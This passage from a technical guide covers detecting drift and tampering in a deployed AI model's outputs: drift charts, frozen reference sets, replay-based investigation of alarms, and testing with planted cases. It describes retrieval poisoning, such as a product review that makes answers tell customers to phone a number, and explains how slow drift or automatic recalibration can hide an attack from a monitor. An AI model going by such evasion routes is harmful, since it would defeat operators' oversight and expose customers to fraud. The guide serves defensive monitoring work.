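0, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 11, 10, 17, 16, 15, 22

and the chart signals drift at the 12th output. In the long run, the total tends to fall by 0.6 per output at an alarm rate of 5% and to rise by 1.0 at a rate of 25%.

A limit of 20 is too low for a busy service, since it would produce a false signal about once every 1,100 outputs. *Many Steps into One* calculates that the chart would still detect the change after about 41 outputs with a limit high enough to give one false signal in about 160,000 outputs. Detection would take 5.7 times as long with equal weights of +1 and −1, because the total would tend to fall even at an alarm rate of 25%. These figures assume independent outcomes. Real alarms often come in bursts, so the operator should set h by running the chart on past traffic.

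The floor at zero prevents a long run of normal outputs from delaying detection of a later change. Without it, 1,000 normal outputs would lower the total to about −600, and it would then take roughly 620 drifted outputs to raise the total to 20.

A single chart for the whole service won't detect an attack on one topic, so the operator can run a separate chart for each topic. If every refund answer suddenly triggers an alarm, the refund chart passes 20 after three answers. Fifty charts give more false signals in total than one, so each needs a higher limit.

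### Renewing the record without absorbing an attack

The operator should start a new record when it announces a new version. Before launch, it can run saved customer questions through the new version, have people check the answers, and use some as the first reference record and others as the calibration set. By the earlier calculation, keeping false alarms at or below 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 calibration cases. Reviewers should look first at the answers that differ most from the old version's, because an attacker may hide a change in a legitimate release.

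A changed fact calls for a narrower update. If the record stores the documents behind each answer, the operator can retire the answers that relied on the old refund policy and keep the rest. Discarding too many answers can lower accuracy. *Many Steps into One* reports a test on real edits to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Most changes were small, with a median of 3.3% of the answers in a group changing per year. Discarding stored answers at every notice of a change lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with keeping them until a detector found them unreliable.

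Notices alone aren't enough, because some changes arrive without one. In a separate experiment with larger edits, the researchers varied the share of edits that the system was told about:

| Edits announced | Outdated answers per 10,000 queries, notices only | With a change detector as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The detector in that experiment could check stored answers against a database. A consistency test usually has no such reference, so its detector can show that answers have changed but not which version is right. If the chart signals drift and the log contains no approved change, the operator should keep the old record and threshold until someone has found the cause. Recalibrating before then would stop the alarms whether a software update or an attack had caused them.

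Constant automatic renewal has the same effect without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the monitor replaces a share λ of its reference with new answers every day, and an attacker shifts the outputs by δ per day. The reference follows behind, and the gap between it and the new outputs settles at

gap = δ / λ

If λ is 5% and δ is 0.01 standard deviations, the gap never exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. If scores rise by the size of the gap, a 5% false alarm rate rises to at most 7.4%. After 200 days, the outputs have moved by two standard deviations, and a monitor that still used the original record would flag 64% of them.

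The same problem affects any comparison of recent outputs with slightly older ones. The log-probability method compares neighbouring 24-hour periods, which suits detecting sudden updates but could miss a change spread over months. B3IT compares new answers with those from its first measurement, so small changes accumulate in the comparison.

A monitor therefore needs a *frozen set* of checked questions and answers that never updates automatically, alongside the record that follows the current version. The most useful questions have stable answers, such as the shop's legal name or the domain where customers pay. When an answer legitimately changes, a named person should approve the replacement, and the old entry should stay on file with its dates. The operator should also store the frozen set where people who can edit the system prompt can't alter it, since an insider could otherwise change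 both.

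## Investigating alarms and checking that the test works

An alarm shows that an answer differs from past answers to similar inputs, but someone still has to find out why. The first step is to save the evidence, including the retrieved text, because an attacker may edit or delete a poisoned page within hours and a link alone would not be enough to repeat the run. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, trace bad answers to the retrieved text behind them. Their system logs each question and answer with the document identifiers and the exact passages that went into the prompt.

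### Finding the cause

The easiest check is to read the neighbours. If their questions are about something else, as with the two revenue reports, the high score means little. If the questions match, the investigator looks for anything in the new customer's case that would justify a different answer.

The next step is to replay the input about ten times, using the saved passages and bypassing any cache. If every replay gives the odd answer, the cause is stable, such as an unusual case, a new policy, an altered system prompt or a poisoned document. If only some do, the cause may be random sampling or an attack that works some of the time. If none do, the original answer may have come from a poisoned cache or a faulty server. Three replays are too few because an attack that shows up in 31% of runs has a 33% chance of not appearing in any of the three, compared with a 2% chance of not appearing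 in any of ten.

Even ten normal replays don't prove that an alarm was false. During the Claude faults of 2025, Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that one bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a fault that made its programming assistant lose its earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that the user had left idle for over an hour. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the fault at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it, and they took more than a week to confirm the cause. A replay should therefore restore the whole session, not only the last question.

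The investigator then replays the input without the retrieved text, and again without any saved memory about the user. If the oddity disappears, it came from whatever was missing, and dropping one document at a time usually shows which document was responsible. Cui and Liu also mask only the suspicious words in a passage, because it may contain one false sentence among many useful ones. Dropping one document at a time fails if two documents contain the same false claim, since one of them always remains. Replaying the input with each document on its own avoids this problem.

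Some tools automate the search. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey, lists several, including ContextCite, which finds the parts of the context that support a statement. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin and reports that it identified the responsible texts with high accuracy across 15 poisoning attacks and seven datasets. These tools look for the fault in the documents, and Cui and Liu explicitly exclude attacks on the model itself.

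To check the model, the investigator again sends the saved prompt and documents several times, now to a frozen copy of the approved version. If the copy gives normal answers and the live system doesn't, something has probably changed in the live model or its serving software. If both give the odd answer, the cause is in the prompt or the documents, or the model has had the fault all along. Sending the same input to a different model can help separate these explanations, but the evidence is weak because models differ in how readily they follow a malicious instruction.

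Version logs show what changed shortly before the odd answer. An unlogged change is more suspicious than a logged one, but an approved change can also be the cause. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction had passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. An investigator can test a single odd answer the same way, by deleting one line of the prompt at a time.

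The last check is a search for other outputs with the same oddity. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example in which the company's models had begun to mention goblins in their metaphors. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. This pattern led OpenAI to a training reward that favoured such metaphors. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, so a search confined to the worst group would have missed part of the problem. OpenAI also looked for other creatures in its training data and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone needs to read a sample of the matches before counting them all as cases.

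### Two alarms followed to the end

Suppose the shop's monitor raises two alarms on the same morning:

| Check | First alarm | Second alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd answer | The refund will go to a gift card | The customer must phone a number to confirm the refund |
| Neighbours | Same question, but those customers had paid by bank card | Same question, same payment method |
| Ten replays | Odd answer in 10 | Odd answer in 6 |
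| Ten replays without retrieved text | Odd answer in 0 | Odd answer in 0 |
| Document responsible | The shop's returns policy | A customer's product review |
| Ten replays on a frozen model, same documents | Odd answer in 10 | Odd answer in 5 |
| Logs | No recent change | Review posted two days ago, nothing else |
| Search for similar outputs | 9 more, all to customers who had paid by gift card | 14 more, about refunds and exchanges |

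The first answer follows the approved refund policy, so its dependence on a retrieved document is not a sign of poisoning. The policy sends refunds for gift card purchases back to the gift card, and this customer had paid with one. The operator closes the alarm as false and adds the payment method to the stored fields, so that the next request like this is compared with more similar past requests.

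In the second case, the difference between six and zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If the retrieved text had no effect, all six odd answers would fall in the first group of ten only about 0.5% of the time. Masking the sentence with the phone number also brings the count to zero, and the frozen model's results show that the live model isn't the cause. The operator removes the review, warns all 15 customers and deletes their answers from the reference record. If only two of those answers had raised alarms, the operator should also find out why the other 13 passed.

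### What to do with the answer in the meantime

An investigation can take hours, and the monitor has to do something with the flagged answer straight away. There are four main options:

| Response | Where it fits | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log it and deliver it | Low-stakes chat | A few minutes of later review | The customer has already read a bad answer |
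| Regenerate it | Answers from a cache, or ones that vary a lot | A second model run and a short delay | The new answer may use the same poisoned document |
| Hold it for review | Payments, account changes, medical or legal advice | The customer waits | It needs reviewers on duty |
| Block it | Matches to a confirmed attack, or actions that nobody can undo | The customer gets no help | An attacker can provoke blocks to disrupt the service |

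The handling of a flagged answer should depend on its possible consequences as well as its anomaly score. For example, an answer that moves money should be held at a score of 4, while a birthday poem with a score of 8 may only need a log entry. When the monitor regenerates an answer, it should keep the original so that investigators can examine it.

### Alarm fatigue and the daily budget

People who see too many false alarms stop paying proper attention to the real ones, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how fatigued analysts who watch company networks for attacks write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's own severity scores. Capable attackers can exploit the gaps this leaves.

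Doctors react in much the same way. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studies of rule-based prescription warnings found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a system that flags statistical outliers among prescriptions, raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's rule-based system, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. A system can also raise fewer alerts by missing more errors, so a lower number isn't an improvement in itself.

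An operator can set an alarm budget from the time its reviewers have:

alarms per day = (number of reviewers × minutes each) / minutes per alarm

Two reviewers who each spend two hours a day on alarms, at six minutes per alarm, can handle 40 a day. The target should be lower because the daily count varies. If alarms are independent and average 30 a day, the count will exceed 40 by chance on about 3% of days. For a service that produces 10,000 outputs a day, 30 alarms is a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Achieving that rate requires at least 333 calibration cases. Reviewers should expect nearly all 30 alarms to be false when manipulation is rare, as in the base-rate calculation.

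The budget also has to cover many topics. Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, faced this problem with hundreds of drugs and laboratory tests in intensive care. They limited the alert rate for each action A to

AlertRate(A) = α × PosRate(A)

where PosRate(A) is how often doctors normally order that drug or test. With α at 0.05, a drug that doctors order in 20% of cases can raise alerts in at most 1%. The researchers estimated that this would produce 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 on a ward of 20 patients. Physicians judged 52% of a sample of 400 alerts to be correct. An output monitor could similarly divide its 30 alarms by each topic's share of the traffic, and then give extra to topics that involve money.

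The number of alarms reviewers can investigate should guide the choice of threshold, but the monitor should still count every alarm, including repeat alarms about one question. If an attack raises 500 alarms in a morning and the monitor keeps only the 30 with the highest scores, the day will look ordinary to reviewers. The monitor should also raise a separate alarm when the count rises suddenly.

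### Whether people find such alarms useful

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. The system learned from 2,878 of them which drugs and laboratory tests patients in a given condition normally receive, then looked for unusual decisions in the records of the other 1,608. The anomaly score was 1 − P(y | x), the estimated probability of a different decision. The system calculated this score for the patient's condition before the decision and again a day later, and used the lower value as the alert score, so a decision scored highly only if it was unusual both times.

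Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, three per alert. An alert counted as useful if at least two of its three reviewers said so. Of the 222 alerts, 121 (55%) were useful, and a majority of the alert's reviewers would have acted on 114. The useful share rose from 25% among the alerts with the lowest scores to about two thirds among those scoring 0.8 or more.

| Type of alert | Useful, all scores | Useful, scores of 0.8 or more |
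| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory test not ordered | 67 of 101 | 51 of 70 |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 32 of 66 | 10 of 19 |
| Drug not given | 22 of 55 | 5 of 10 |
| All | 121 of 222 | 66 of 99 |

Part of the rise comes from the mix of alert types. Alerts about missing laboratory tests, the type that physicians found most useful, made up 70 of the 99 high-scoring alerts but only 31 of the other 123. Within each type, high-scoring alerts were also more often useful, although very few drug alerts scored high. A useful alert had a higher score than a useless one 64% of the time (an AUROC of 0.64), so the score helps in choosing which alerts to check first but is a poor basis for deciding which to ignore.

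The 55% is probably higher than a hospital would see across all alerts. The researchers chose the 222 from 4,870 candidates and favoured those with high scores. The physicians also reviewed old cases without the interruptions of a working ward. Any two physicians in the same group agreed on whether an alert was useful for only 59% to 80% of the alerts. MedGuard, a related system that also learns from past prescriptions, has since done about as well in daily use. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts.

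Much of this doesn't apply to free text, where a monitor has only an imperfect measure of the distance between responses instead of a probability. The physicians were also judging whether an alert would help a patient. Medical errors are fairly common; Hauskrecht and colleagues cite estimates from about 6% to 16%. Tampering is likely far rarer, so a much smaller share of a text monitor's alarms would be real. The physicians reviewed only alerts, so the study doesn't show how many errors the system missed.

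The causes of the false alarms probably do apply to text monitors. In one case, the system recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. This information was only in the written notes, which the system didn't use. A text monitor that stores questions without the earlier messages in the conversation will make the same kind of mistake.

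### Testing with planted cases

Real attacks are too rare to measure the detection rate, so the operator has to plant altered outputs and count how many the monitor flags. These should differ in kind and in size:

| Kind of change | Small version | Large version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | One digit of an account number | Five days becomes fifty |
| Link | One letter of the domain | A completely different site |
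| Instruction | "Must" becomes "should" | An added request for card details |
| Recommendation | One fictional product in a long report | The whole answer promotes it |
| Omission | A missing safety warning | A refusal to answer |

Editing finished answers is quick, but the edited answers keep most of their original wording, and answers from a real attack might not. The operator should therefore also plant some cases earlier in the process, for example by adding a false document or a changed system prompt to a test copy of the system and letting the model write the answers. The operator should keep all planted cases away from customers, the reference record and the calibration set, where they would raise the threshold.

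In 2008, Valko and colleagues planted anomalies by reversing recorded decisions about whether to order a blood test. Their detector raised 84 correct alarms and 453 false ones, a precision of 15.6%. The hospital's existing rule raised 136 correct alarms and 1,752 false ones, a precision of 7.2%. The new detector was more precise but found fewer of the anomalies because it raised far fewer alarms, so the two precisions don't show which is better at the same false alarm rate. The new detector did, however, do better on the researchers' curves over all thresholds. A report on a consistency test should give the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, say 0.3%, measured on held-out honest outputs.

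The share of planted cases can also affect the result if the detector's training data includes them. Valko, Valizadegan and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection Using Soft Harmonic Functions*, reversed 3% of the labels at random, then repeated the test with shares from 1% to 10% and found the same trends. Random reversals are a mild test, however, because an attacker would choose the changes the detector is least likely to flag.

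A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If the monitor misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it catches all n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 cases, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The largest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no misses in 60 is 4.9%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The same method gives these limits:

| Planted cases | Misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
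| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The first row matters when an operator divides 60 cases among six kinds of attack, because each kind then gets only ten cases. Even if the monitor catches all ten, it could still miss a quarter of attacks of that kind. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and 60 variants of one refund answer are closer to a single case than to 60 independent ones. Whatever the sample size, the limit on the miss rate applies only to attacks like the ones planted in the test.

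The operator should repeat the test after every change to the model, the system prompt, the embedding model or the threshold. Each repeat should include some new cases, because a monitor tuned on the old ones will look better on them than it really is. Past incidents make good test cases. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. In 2026 it ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the Claude Code problems. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the idle-session bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

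The operator should also mix some planted cases with the real alarms in the reviewers' queue, because flagging an answer doesn't help if a tired reviewer dismisses it. If the monitor flags 90% of the planted answers and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the operator catches 63% overall.
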